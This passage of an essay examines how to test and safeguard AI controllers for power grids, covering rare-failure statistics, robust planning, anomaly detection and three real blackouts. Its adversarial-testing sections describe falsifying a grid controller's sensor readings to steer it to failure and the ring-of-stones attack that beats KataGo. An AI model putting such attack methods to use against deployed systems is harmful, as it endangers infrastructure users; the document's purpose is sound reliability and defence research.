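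Van Soest and colleagues also distinguish between AI behind the meter, on the customer's side, and AI in front of it, on the side of the generators and the network. They found evidence that AI behind the meter improves energy security but no evidence that AI in front of it does, though they warn that their method may have missed a benefit there. This weakens the objection about delay. The measured benefits come from systems in separate buildings, where one failure does little damage and an owner can return to an ordinary thermostat. The case for caution is strongest for software that controls generators and transmission lines, and the study found no benefit there that would be lost by waiting.

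The division is imperfect, because a virtual power plant ties many buildings together. In separate grid simulations, RAND researchers also found that overall performance began to decline once enough operators used AI. *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelly and colleagues, 2025) links this decline to particular conditions, such as a lack of limits on what the players may do. RAND recommends letting companies test such software in regulatory sandboxes before it touches the real grid, and requiring them to report where they use AI. Testing would delay each application for as long as the tests take, and how much safety it adds depends on whether the tests can find failures that almost never occur.

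## Testing for rare catastrophic failures

The simplest test of a controller is to run it under ordinary conditions and count how often it fails. This works for failures that happen every week. If a failure should happen less than once in a lifetime, the count will almost certainly be zero, which is only weak evidence that the failure is that rare.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a system has the same chance p of failing in every trial, and the trials are independent. Its chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. If p were large, a clean record would take a lot of luck, so a tester can reject every value of p that would give a clean record less than 5% of the time. The largest value left satisfies

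(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If n independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. This rule gives the earlier figure of 3% a year for 100 grid-years without a failure.

A controller that makes a decision every five minutes makes about 105,000 a year. If a regulator wants fewer than one catastrophe a century, the controller must fail less than once in 10.5 million decisions. To show this, it must make three times as many decisions, about 31.5 million, without a catastrophe, which takes 300 years. Counting weeks instead of decisions gives the same result, because a century has about 5,200 weeks and three times that is 300 years. If the controller fails once during the test, the test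 must run for about 474 years in total to meet the same standard of proof.

One catastrophe a century, or roughly one per million hours, is also a lenient standard. The requirement most often quoted for airliners is less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even this is not excessive. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that barely met it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

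In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long it would take to test software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testers running one copy would wait 1.14 million years on average to see it fail, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies. Engineers had hoped to avoid this wait by fixing bugs as they appeared and extrapolating the improvement in reliability. Butler and Finelli fitted such a trend to data from an earlier experiment. For one program, the trend reached the target only after 23 bugs had been fixed, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

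Littlewood and Strigini came to a similar conclusion using Bayesian statistics, which treats probability as a degree of belief that is updated with evidence. For an observer with no prior opinion about a program, the chance that it runs for another t hours after t0 hours without failure is t0/(t0 + t). After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has a 50% chance of running for another 1,000. For an observer to give it a 50% chance of running for a million more hours after the same test, they must have been nearly that confident before testing began.

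Their argument also applies to repairs. A fix can introduce a new fault, and they saw no way to gain confidence that it had not except to run the program for a long time again. If a controller's owner retrains it every few months, much of the 300 years of running would have to be repeated for each new version.

### Faster than real time

A simulator can run through centuries of operation in days. If one simulated decision takes a tenth of a second, 31.5 million of them take about 36 days on a single computer. Butler and Finelli conceded that testers can measure even extreme levels of reliability this way if a slow system can be run very fast. They doubted that this would help much in practice, because slower systems usually need more computing for each decision and someone must also determine whether each answer was right.

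Computers have since become much faster and cheaper. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agreed that very long simulated tests had become feasible. The main doubt is then about the test equipment and the program that judges whether each result is correct. They also objected to readers who thought they had set a fixed limit on what testing can show, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) likewise argued that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

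Published tests of AI for power grids are still fairly short. Many use Grid2Op, an open-source simulator built for a series of competitions in running a power network. *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) describes one of its standard data sets, for a small network with 14 buses (the junctions where lines, generators and customers connect). It has 1,004 scenarios of 8,064 five-minute steps, or about 77 years of operation. Surviving all of them would show, at best, that a controller fails less than once in 26 years. *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* (2025) uses a competition test set of 52 one-week scenarios and repeats it with 20 random seeds, which gives 20 years of operation but only one year of different scenarios.

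Most of those steps are also uneventful. The controller in *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) acts only when the grid enters a hazardous state, and a tester learns little from the hours in between.

### Searching for failures

Adversarial testing means searching for the inputs or situations in which a system fails worst. The tester first decides what counts as a failure and which conditions the search may vary, such as demand, weather or the lines out of service. The tester then scores each condition by how likely it seems to cause a failure, runs the system on the highest-scoring conditions, and uses the results to improve the scoring. This repeats until something fails or the budget runs out.

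Rare failures are hard to learn to predict. If a system fails once in 100,000 runs, the first 10,000 runs will probably all be successes, which don't show where the failures are. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018), a DeepMind paper, describes a way around this. A system that learns by trial and error goes through many weaker versions during training, and these fail often. The researchers recorded the starting conditions of those runs and whether each run failed, then trained a neural network to predict failure from the starting conditions and the stage of training. To test the finished system, they drew a large batch of random starting conditions (1,000 in one task and 10,000 in the other), ran the system only on the one with the highest predicted risk of failure, and then drew a new batch.

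They tried this on two simulated tasks. In the first, a program drove a racing car round randomly generated tracks, and any collision with a wall was a failure. In the second, a program kept a humanoid body standing, and a fall was a failure. The results below are for the median of five trained systems in each task:

| Method | Driving: runs to first failure | Driving: time | Humanoid: runs to first failure | Humanoid: time |
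|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 1,000 | 2.7 hours | 110,000 | 77 hours |
| Search with predictor | 5 | 1.1 minutes | 33 | 6 minutes |

Training the predictor took another 5 minutes for driving and 70 minutes for the humanoid. Including that time, the search was still 27 times faster than random testing for driving and 61 times faster for the humanoid. The researchers also tried a simpler method, which reruns the conditions that caused failures in training. This needed about 10,000 runs on the humanoid. It found no failures in one of the five humanoid systems, because that system had learned to handle those cases, though it still had other weaknesses.

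Training the humanoid took fewer than 300,000 runs. By the rule of three, a random tester would need about 330,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing even one fall, so a tester could use as many runs as training did and still wrongly conclude that the system never falls. The researchers also compared 50 versions of the humanoid controller from different points in training. Random testing could not rank 36 of them because none of the 36 failed during testing. The version chosen using the predictor was more than three times as reliable as the one random testing would pick. The last version was not reliably the best, so a developer who ships the newest version by default may pass over a more reliable one.

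### From a biased search to a failure rate

A search finds failures far more often than they would occur in service, so its raw count says nothing about their real frequency. Importance sampling corrects for this. Let P(x) be the real probability of condition x, and Q(x) the probability with which the tester chooses it. Each failure then counts not as 1 but as P(x)/Q(x), and the estimated failure rate is the total of these weights divided by the number of tests. If f(x) is the chance of failure under condition x, the average result is

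Σ Q(x) × [P(x)/Q(x)] × f(x) = Σ P(x) × f(x)

The Q's cancel and leave the true failure rate.

Suppose one day in 1,000 brings a severe storm, and a controller fails on 1% of storm days and never otherwise. Its true failure rate is one in 100,000 days. A tester who simulates 10,000 random days has about a 90% chance of seeing no failures. A tester who makes half of the 10,000 days stormy will see about 50 failures. To correct for the extra storms, the tester weights each failure by the real share of storm days divided by the simulated share, which is 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. The weighted failures add up to 0.1, and dividing by 10,000 days gives the true rate of one in 100,000.

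The method can go wrong if the tester misjudges which conditions cause failures. Suppose the controller also fails on one calm day in 100,000, which doubles its true failure rate. The tester has only about a 5% chance of seeing such a failure in 5,000 calm days. In the other 95% of tests, the estimate is about half the true rate. When a calm failure does appear, it carries a weight of about 2 and pushes the estimate to roughly ten times the true rate. The estimates are right on average, but most testers run the test only once, and most of them would get an estimate that is too low. If the tester leaves out calm days altogether, calm failures never appear and the average is wrong too.

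Uesato and colleagues proved that the most efficient choice is to make Q(x) proportional to P(x) × √f(x). If two conditions are equally common but one is 100 times as likely to cause failure, it should therefore be tested ten times as often. Since nobody knows f(x), they used their predictor in its place. A poor predictor makes the estimate noisier but leaves it correct on average, as long as the predicted chance of failure is never zero where failure is possible. To get within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time, they needed 750 runs instead of 11,000 for driving, and 15,000 instead of 510,000 for the humanoid. These reductions are much smaller than those for finding a first failure, because an estimate has to account for every kind of failure rather than just one.

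### Results on power grids

Researchers have applied both ideas to grids, but mostly separately. Some estimate how often a grid with conventional controls will fail, and others attack an AI controller without estimating how often the attack would arise.

*Efficient Sampling and Sensitivity Analysis of Rare Transient Instability Events* (Liu, Wang and Wang, 2025) estimates the risk that a short circuit destabilizes a small simulated grid with nine buses and two wind farms. The short circuit lasts for six cycles of the current before breakers clear it. The grid's margin is how much longer the fault could have lasted before the generators fell out of step, and a negative margin means that they do. It depends on three uncertain loads and two uncertain wind speeds. The researchers simulated 1,000 random combinations of these, kept the 100 with the smallest margins, and generated 900 similar combinations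 that were at least as bad. They repeated this until the 100 smallest margins were all negative. Each round kept the worst tenth of the previous one, so the combinations left after three rounds represent a thousandth of the original probability. About 49% of those were unstable, so the overall risk is about 0.049%.

This method, subset simulation, took about 3,700 simulations, and its risk estimate agreed closely with a benchmark from 100,000 random simulations. When the researchers ran 100 random tests of 3,700 simulations each, 22 found no instability and so estimated the risk as zero. None of 100 subset simulation runs gave an estimate of zero, though the lowest was about a third of the benchmark. Subset simulation also produced hundreds of unstable cases, which showed that the main cause was unusually low demand at one bus. An engineer looking for overloads might not have suspected this.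 Raising demand at that bus, for instance by charging storage, made the grid more stable.

Related methods are developing quickly. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026) describes a method that saves the state of a simulation whenever it moves closer to failure and starts further runs from that point. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) reports accurate estimates in numerical examples for probabilities from one in 100 down to one in 100,000. A catastrophe that happens once a century has a probability of about one in 5,200 in any given week, which is within that range, but these examples are much simpler than a national grid.

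Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, tested an existing Grid2Op AI controller that relieves overloaded lines on the 14-bus network. They falsified the measurements it received, without changing the grid itself, and compared three kinds of interference over 35 episodes of up to 28 days. The first introduced random errors, such as a missing reading, which lasted half an hour on average. The second changed every reading at every step by up to 10%, in the direction most likely to steer the controller away from its best action. The third was a learning program that practised against the controller to find when and how to interfere.

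In the first two tests, the controller's total reward and the time it kept the grid running mostly stayed above 90% of normal, except when the random interference introduced a new error at every step. Against the learned adversary, both measures and the reward per action fell below 30% of normal. If the researchers had stopped after the first two tests, they would have had good reason to call the controller robust. However, the learned adversary could also replace readings with zero or a huge number, so some of its success may come from these more powerful changes rather than from better targeting.

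The learned adversary resembles adaptive stress testing, in which a learning program looks for the most probable route to failure, but Tjhay and colleagues did not reward their adversary for finding probable routes. Their result shows what a capable attacker could do to this controller but not how often the controller would fail in ordinary service, and a grid operator would want to know both.

### When the search finds nothing

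A search may find no failures simply because it was weak. The 3/n bound on the failure rate applies only if the tester chose conditions at their real frequencies or corrected for the difference. The method of Uesato and colleagues relies on the finished system failing in ways related to how its weaker versions fail, and they acknowledge that it would not be enough if those failures were entirely different.

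Subset simulation has a different weakness, because it needs a margin that shrinks as failure approaches. A grid with conventional controls usually has one, since frequency or line loading worsens gradually, but software may not. Littlewood and Strigini observed that software tends to fail on particular, non-obvious combinations of events rather than from too much of some measurable stress. A learned controller could keep a comfortable margin right up to the one input that makes it open the wrong breaker, and the margin would then not guide the search toward that input.

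The testers reply that random testing is usually worse. If it has almost no chance of finding a failure within the testing budget, any reasonable search is an improvement. Uesato and colleagues suggest running both in parallel and trusting the random result if it finds several failures, which at worst doubles the amount of testing. This is a good argument for searching, but a search that finds nothing is still weak evidence that no failures exist. Showing that no input in a set causes a failure takes a mathematical proof.

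### Faults missing from the simulator

No search can find a failure that its simulator cannot produce. The 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal began mainly with voltage problems, not a cascade of overloaded lines, according to *Cascading Failures and Critical Infrastructures in Future Renewable European Power Systems* (2026). A simulator that tracked only overloads would have missed the cause, however long it ran. *Real-Time Stochastic Assessment of Dynamic N-1 Grid Contingencies* (2025), which covers rare-event sampling for grids, explicitly leaves out voltage regulation. Judging by its title, *Computing Rare Probabilities of Voltage Collapse* (2026) addresses that gap.

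Testers can add a fault to the simulator once they know about it, and can train a controller on the failures they find. But the rare-event estimate also depends on P(x), the assumed frequency of each condition. If severe storms become twice as common as testers assumed, the controller in the storm example will fail twice as often as the test predicted, and the simulation would not reveal the error.

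Designers sometimes leave a known fault out of a controller's checks. One controller in *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* simulates the loss of single lines before it acts, but its designers excluded line 93 because losing that line always starts a cascade within three steps. This is understandable, since every action would fail the check for line 93, so including it would not help the controller choose. But the controller can then pass its own N-1 check on a grid that does not meet the N-1 criterion.

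### Failures that come together

The rule of three assumes independent trials, but neighbouring five-minute decisions are far from independent. A week-long heatwave contains 2,016 of them, yet it is closer to one trial of how a controller handles heatwaves. The 31.5 million decisions may therefore provide much less evidence than the same number of independent trials would.

Running many copies doesn't fully solve this. A hundred utilities using the same controller would collect 300 years of experience in three, but they would all have the same flaws in their controllers, and some would experience the same weather. Building several different controllers and letting them vote helps less than it would if they failed independently. As Littlewood and Strigini explain, some inputs are harder than others, so an input that defeats one version is more likely to defeat another, even if separate teams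 wrote them.

Simulated faults are often more independent than real ones. In the Grid2Op set-up of *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control*, an opponent disconnects lines at random, waits between attacks and lets each line return to service automatically. The three Ohio lines that failed in 2003 did so within 36 minutes of each other, for shared reasons. Testers can build shared causes into their models. *Heavy tails in dynamic flow networks* (2026) does this by allowing the first failures in a cascade to be correlated, for instance among lines in wooded areas. But estimating how strong the correlations are requires data from the rare events themselves.

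Given these limits, Littlewood and Strigini suggest that society could accept a less strict requirement for some systems, at least early in their working life, and openly treat this as a political decision about acceptable risk. If tests of a grid controller support a claim of no more than one serious failure in ten years, an operator could first use it where that rate would be tolerable, such as managing a single district with a conventional backup, and extend its authority as it runs for more years without a serious failure.

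## Preparing for conditions the model gets wrong or leaves out

A test covers only what its simulator represents, so a controller also needs a way to behave acceptably when its model of the grid is wrong. Dietterich collected eight ideas for this from AI research. Four address known unknowns, which are uncertain quantities that the model represents, and four address unknown unknowns, which the model leaves out.

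| Aimed at | Idea | What the designer does |
|---|---|---|
| Known unknowns | Robust optimisation | Plans for the worst case within a stated range |
| Known unknowns | Regularisation | Penalises complicated models during training, so that they don't memorise their data |
| Known unknowns | Risk-sensitive objectives | Gives extra weight to the worst outcomes |
| Known unknowns | Robust inference | Looks for conclusions that hold across a whole set of plausible probabilities |
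| Unknown unknowns | Detecting model failure | Has the system decline to act on cases unlike its training data |
| Unknown unknowns | Causal models | Represents what causes what, which carries over to new settings better than correlations do |
| Unknown unknowns | Portfolios | Combines several different methods |
| Unknown unknowns | Expanding the model | Adds missing facts |

Robust optimisation, risk-sensitive objectives, failure detection and portfolios translate most directly into decisions about a grid.

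### Planning against an opponent with a budget

An ordinary optimiser takes its best guess u about the uncertain quantities and finds the plan x with the lowest cost f(x, u). A robust optimiser allows for every u in a set U and solves

minimise over x the maximum over u in U of f(x, u)

This is a game in which the planner moves first and an opponent then picks the most damaging conditions in U. If the opponent's choices are unlimited, the plan will be very poor because it has to allow for absurdly bad cases. The usual remedy is to give the opponent a budget B, which limits the total deviation of all quantities from their expected values. Solving the problem for several values of B shows how much the planner has to give up for each increase in protection. If the original problem is linear and the ranges are simple, the budgeted version is also linear and easy for computers to solve.

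Suppose an operator must buy reserve power in case ten wind farms miss their forecasts, and each farm either meets its forecast or falls 100 megawatts short. To plan for an opponent who can make all ten fall short, the operator buys 1,000 megawatts. With a budget that limits the opponent to 300 megawatts of total shortfall, the operator buys only 300. If each farm has an independent 5% chance of falling short, the total shortfall will exceed 300 megawatts only about one time in 1,000. But if a weather front arrives late, all ten farms may fall short together, leaving the operator 700 megawatts short.

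The N-1 criterion is a constraint of the same kind. Let u_i be 1 if component i has failed and 0 if it works. The plan must then keep the grid stable and within its emergency ratings for every combination with

Σ u_i ≤ 1

An N-2 standard requires a grid to survive the loss of any two components, rather than any one. At a tenth of a second per simulation, one computer could check the loss of each line on a 1,000-line grid in 100 seconds, but it would need 14 hours for the 499,500 pairs and about 192 days for the triples. A thousand computers could check the pairs in under a minute, so computing time is only part of the reason most operators stop at one. To survive the loss of any pair, the grid would also need more spare lines and generators, which customers would have to pay for.

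The budget also assumes that operators have time to recover before the opponent moves again. On 4 July 2025 a wire broke in the Czech Republic and a 400-kilovolt line tripped, an ordinary N-1 event. A couple of minutes later, generation in one part of the system fell unexpectedly and other lines became overloaded, according to *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026) by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators. Under the 30-minute rule that applied in North America in 2003, the operators would still have had most of their time left.

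Robust optimisation also explains why regularisation works, at least in one case. Dietterich describes a proof by Shie Mannor and colleagues about the linear support vector machine, a simple kind of classifier. Training it with a penalty on complexity is equivalent to training it against an opponent who may shift the training examples, and the strength of the penalty equals the limit on the opponent's total shift. A developer who sets the penalty is therefore choosing how much error in the data to guard against.

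### Paying to avoid the worst outcomes

Worst-case planning ignores how likely each condition is, and planning for the average hides disasters. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is a compromise between them. At level α, it is the average cost over the worst fraction α of outcomes. Suppose one plan costs 100 in most years but has a 1% chance of costing 5,000, and another always costs 160:

| Measure | Risky plan | Safe plan |
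|---|---|---|
| Average of all outcomes | 149 | 160 |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 590 | 160 |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 1,080 | 160 |
| CVaR, worst 1% | 5,000 | 160 |

The 1,080 is the average over the worst 5% of outcomes, a fifth of which are disasters (0.2 × 5,000 + 0.8 × 100). A planner who minimises the average over all outcomes would choose the risky plan, while one who minimises CVaR would choose the safe plan if the CVaR covers less than about the worst 82% of outcomes.

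The average is also unreliable here because it depends on the chance of a rare blackout, which nobody can estimate precisely enough. If the real chance is 1.3% instead of 1%, the risky plan costs 163.7 on average and is the worse choice even by that measure.

CVaR protects against such errors up to a known size. Yinlam Chow and colleagues proved in 2015 that minimising CVaR at level α is the same as minimising the average cost against an opponent who may multiply the model's probability of any sequence of events by up to 1/α. In the example, a level of 5% lets the opponent raise the chance of disaster from 1% to 20%, and the average cost is again 0.2 × 5,000 + 0.8 × 100 = 1,080. A planner who uses the worst 5% has therefore allowed for disasters being up to 20 times as likely as the model predicts.

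This protection only covers events that the model considers possible, because multiplying a probability of zero by 20 leaves it at zero. For example, a planner who is very cautious about storms still has no defence against a turbine setting that nobody told them about.

### Training against an opponent

Nobody can solve the minimax problem exactly for a learned controller, so developers use adversarial training. An opponent searches for conditions that make the controller fail, and the controller then trains on them.

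Power-grid researchers have tried a mild form of this in "Learning to Run a Power Network", a series of contests led by the French transmission operator RTE. One track of the 2020 contest included an opponent that disconnected lines at unpredictable times. The winning team, from the Chinese company Baidu, trained a neural network to propose a short list of actions, which the controller simulated before choosing one. The controller still failed to keep the grid running in some test scenarios. The opponent picked its lines largely at random, so the contest tested resistance to random failures more than resistance to an attacker who has studied the controller. These can be very different. Tjhay and colleagues found that random errors barely affected a grid controller, while a learned adversary severely impaired it.

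In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary against KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human. The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it lost to amateurs. It got KataGo to form a ring of stones and then surrounded the ring, and KataGo did not detect the threat until it was too late to save the stones. One of the researchers, an amateur player, learned the method and used it to beat KataGo without a computer's help.

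One possible defence is to train the program on games it lost. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences. The first, already used by KataGo's developers, added hand-made examples of the attack to its training. The others were repeated rounds of adversarial training and a different kind of neural network. Some stopped the known attacks, but none withstood a newly trained adversary. Most of the new attacks were variations on the same ring.

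Go has simple, fully known rules, and researchers can simulate as many games as their computing resources allow. If adversarial training can't remove a single known weakness there, it is unlikely to do so on a grid whose model is incomplete. But the Go results matter most for deliberate attacks, where an attacker can study the controller and choose a sequence of faults that defeats it. Faults caused by storms aren't chosen this way, so adversarial training may still be a good way to prepare for accidents.

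### Grid models that lose a line

A controller that plans for the loss of a line needs to predict what will happen afterwards. Conventional software does this by solving the power flow equations with the Newton–Raphson method, which starts from a guess and keeps correcting it until the power entering and leaving each bus balances. The answer is almost exact, but the calculation is slow on a large grid. A neural network can predict the flows about 145 times faster.

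Dogoulis, Jimenez and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Analysis of AI Models in Critical Energy Systems*, checked whether such networks still work under the N-1 criterion. They took models that had trained only on intact grids and tested each on 2,000 cases with every line in service and 2,000 with one line removed. The test grids had 14 and 118 buses. The table gives the mean squared error for four of the ten combinations of model and grid:

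| Model | Grid | All lines in service | One line removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PowerFlowNet, large | 14 buses | 0.051 | 1.467 |
| PowerFlowNet, medium | 118 buses | 0.184 | 4.184 |
| ResNet, small | 118 buses | 0.113 | 7.897 |
| ResNet, medium | 118 buses | 0.594 | 4.536 |

Across all ten combinations, the squared error grew by a factor of 8 to 70. Squaring exaggerates the change, so the typical error in the predicted current grew less, by a factor of about three to eight. The study does not report how often a model missed an overload, so we can't tell how many of these errors would have misled an operator.

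The change in the models' ranking is more worrying. On the larger grid, the small ResNet was the most accurate of five models with every line in service, so a utility choosing by ordinary accuracy would have picked it, but it was the second worst when a line was removed. The medium ResNet went from worst to second best.

When Dogoulis and colleagues included a missing line in only about 1% of the training cases, the large PowerFlowNet's error fell from 1.467 to 0.141, and at 10% it fell to 0.078. They describe the test cases inconsistently, as single losses on the small grid in one place and as a mixture of single and double losses on both grids in another, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain, but every model improved with more of these cases. The developers knew that lines could go missing but had left this condition out of the training data. Adding it dealt with much of the problem,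 but developers can do this only for conditions that someone has thought of.

### Knowing when to abstain

A system that cannot handle an unfamiliar case might at least recognise it. In the design Dietterich describes, an anomaly detector gives each input x a score A(x) that measures how much it differs from the training data. The system abstains if the score exceeds a threshold τ and otherwise answers as usual.

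He encountered the problem when his group trained a computer vision system to identify 54 kinds of insects found in American streams. The system did well on test photographs of those insects, but real samples also contain leaves, twigs and other species, and it had to put each of them into one of its 54 categories. The team set it to abstain when its confidence was low. It rejected more than 20% of the familiar insects and accepted more than 20% of the unfamiliar objects at the threshold where the two error rates were equal.

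In a test on printed letters, a separate anomaly detector did better than confidence scores, but to miss fewer than 5% of unfamiliar letters, it had to reject half of the familiar ones. A grid controller that makes a decision every five minutes makes about 105,000 a year. If one in 1,000 of those decisions involved unfamiliar conditions, a detector with the same error rates would catch about 100 of the 105 unfamiliar cases. It would also raise about 52,000 false alarms, or one every ten minutes, and the operators would soon stop paying attention to them.

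Larger neural networks did not solve the problem of detecting unfamiliar inputs. *AI in Open Worlds* (Dietterich, 2024) reviews experiments on a network that had learned 80 categories of image and then saw 20 new ones. Each detector was measured by how often it gave a random unfamiliar image a higher anomaly score than a random familiar one, so guessing would score 0.5. Two standard detectors applied to the network's internal features scored 0.51 and 0.44. The best method, which treated an image as more likely to be unfamiliar when the network's highest raw score for any category was low, reached 0.72. Later work with better-trained networks reached between 0.73 and 0.91.

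Dietterich's explanation is that a network learns only the features it needs to tell its known categories apart. It therefore reacts to the absence of familiar features in an image, not to the presence of new ones. It would still classify an elephant with wings as an elephant, because the trunk and ears are present and no feature responds to wings. The equivalent on a grid would be an emergency in which every familiar reading looks normal and the problem lies in something the model has no feature for. Dietterich expects training on much broader data to help, because it would give the network more features for detecting anything unusual.

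Unlike photographs, power grids obey known equations, which a program can use to check a neural network's predictions. It puts the predicted voltages into the power-flow equations and tests whether power balances at every bus. If it doesn't, the program can discard the prediction and run the slow calculation. The check is reliable only if the equations use an accurate map of the grid. In 2003, MISO's software detected a mismatch between its measurements and its model of the grid, but the staff took hours to get a reliable picture.

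Abstaining is also harder for a controller than for a classifier. A classifier can leave an insect it is unsure about for an expert to identify later, but a grid keeps running while its controller declines to act, so a person or another system has to take over. A 2021 contest, "Learning to Run a Power Network with Trust", asked controllers to raise an alarm when they lacked confidence in their next actions. Each alarm used up part of a limited budget of the operator's attention, so a controller gained nothing by raising alarms constantly.

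### Several methods instead of one

If no single method is reliable, a designer can use several. One example in Dietterich's address is SATzilla, a program for logic puzzles that require finding values to satisfy a long list of constraints. Different solvers do well on different puzzles. SATzilla first runs one solver for five seconds and then another for two seconds, which is enough to solve roughly half of the puzzles. If both fail, it measures 48 features of the puzzle and uses them to choose one of seven solvers for the remaining time. On 1,490 puzzles with a limit of 20 minutes each, the best single solver solved about 80% and SATzilla solved 92%.

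SATzilla works so well partly because a solver's answer can be checked against the constraints. Most control decisions have no such test, because nobody can confirm that an action was safe until its consequences have occurred. A portfolio of controllers therefore has to vote or defer to one member, and Littlewood and Strigini warn that difficult inputs tend to make several versions fail at once. A portfolio is much more useful where a quick check exists, as it does for power flows.

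Dietterich also wants systems to understand one thing in several ways, an idea he takes from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. For example, a child recognises a toy arch both by its shape and by having to change hands when pushing a car through it. For a grid, this could mean judging a disturbance by voltage as well as frequency, so that an error in one measurement doesn't determine the response. Five neural networks trained on the same frequency data would provide much less protection, even if their outputs were combined by voting.

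### A storm, a fire and a sunny day

Three grid emergencies show how much these ideas would have helped when a model lacked the decisive fact.

On 28 September 2016, a storm with tornadoes brought down transmission lines in South Australia. The final report of the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO), which runs the state's grid, describes six voltage dips in about two minutes. Nine wind farms then cut their output by 456 megawatts in less than seven seconds, because a protective setting limited how many dips their turbines would tolerate in a short time. Power surged in from neighbouring Victoria to replace the loss, the link between the two states tripped, and frequency fell too fast for automatic load shedding to prevent a blackout. About 850,000 customers lost power. AEMO had not known about the setting, because the wind turbine models it had received did not include it. Its later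 simulations indicated that the state would have stayed connected and avoided the blackout if the wind farms had not cut their output.

Six weeks earlier, the Blue Cut fire in California had caused a series of short circuits on transmission lines. After one of them, nearly 1,200 megawatts of solar generation went offline. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets and enforces grid standards, attributed about 700 megawatts of this loss to a measurement error. Solar plants use inverters to turn the panels' direct current into alternating current. The short circuit briefly distorted the current's waveform, and the inverters calculated a frequency below 57 Hz when the real frequency never fell below 59.8 Hz. They shut down almost instantly.

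The swing equation could have exposed this error. Even if a 60 Hz grid with an inertia constant of 4 seconds lost all its generation, its frequency would fall at 60 × 1 / (2 × 4) = 7.5 Hz per second and take 0.4 seconds to reach 57 Hz. An inverter that measured the same fall in a few hundredths of a second could have flagged its reading as wrong. The industry adopted an even simpler fix by making the inverters wait before they act on a frequency reading.

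The western grid could absorb a loss of that size, so the fire did not cause a blackout. It was a near miss, and Dietterich argues that organisations should treat near misses as symptoms of undiscovered faults. NERC did so, but the repair covered only the fault NERC had found. When another Californian fire cut off about 900 megawatts of solar output in October 2017, the frequency error did not recur, but some inverters tripped on brief voltage spikes.

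Voltage was also the problem in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, when more than 50 million people lost power. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) summarises the findings of a 49-member expert panel, which called the event the first of its kind. The weather was mild and the grid had plenty of power. Twice in the half hour before the collapse, power swung back and forth across the network. Operators stopped the swings by cutting exports and reconnecting lines, which left some lines lightly loaded. Lightly loaded high-voltage lines produce reactive power, which raises the voltage unless something absorbs it.

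Spain's wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, regardless of voltage. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, an account of the final report, describes large renewable plants cutting their output by about 500 megawatts after 12:32, just as voltages were rising. The plants then absorbed less reactive power, which pushed voltages higher. At a hypothetical ratio of one megavar for every five megawatts, a 500-megawatt cut would reduce absorption by 100 megavars.

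At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada tripped on high voltage and disconnected 355 megawatts of generation, according to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), the panel's presentation to the press. Another 727 megawatts disconnected at 12:33:16, and 928 megawatts more in the next two seconds. Each plant that tripped stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more plants tripped. By 12:33:21 the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected.

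In Iberia, unlike in South Australia, there was no single missing fact. The fixed ratio was in the regulations. Spain permitted voltages up to 435 kilovolts, and some generators were entitled to disconnect at that same level, which left no margin. Other facts were harder to obtain. Some plants had protective settings that broke the rules, and rooftop solar panels disconnected in numbers that no operator could see. Enlit, a trade publication, notes that small solar units could trip even while the transmission grid's voltage was within acceptable limits. EPRI, an American electricity research institute, adds that the number of voltage-controlling generators scheduled that day was the lowest recorded in 2025.

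AI has also received some of the blame for the Iberian blackout. *Structural Alignment for Reliable Industrial AI* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) says that AI systems for forecasting and stability support failed to give early warning, but it does not name any such system. The panel's published summary and presentation do not mention AI. The paper also says that a loss of about 15 gigawatts in five seconds triggered the blackout, whereas the panel describes a cascade that began with much smaller losses over more than a minute. The blackout is good evidence about incomplete models, but the panel's published findings do not show that AI failed.

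### What would have helped

In all three events, somebody knew the missing facts. The turbine manufacturers knew about the limit on voltage dips, and the inverter manufacturers knew how their products calculated frequency. A grid operator may not know to ask about a fact that is in someone else's manual. Expanding the model would therefore have been the most direct remedy, and it depended more on contracts and inspections than on AI research. But each added fact may be wrong, and the error will then affect the model's other conclusions. Adding facts also works best after an event has shown what is missing, as when AEMO knew to ask about the turbine setting once that setting had caused a blackout.

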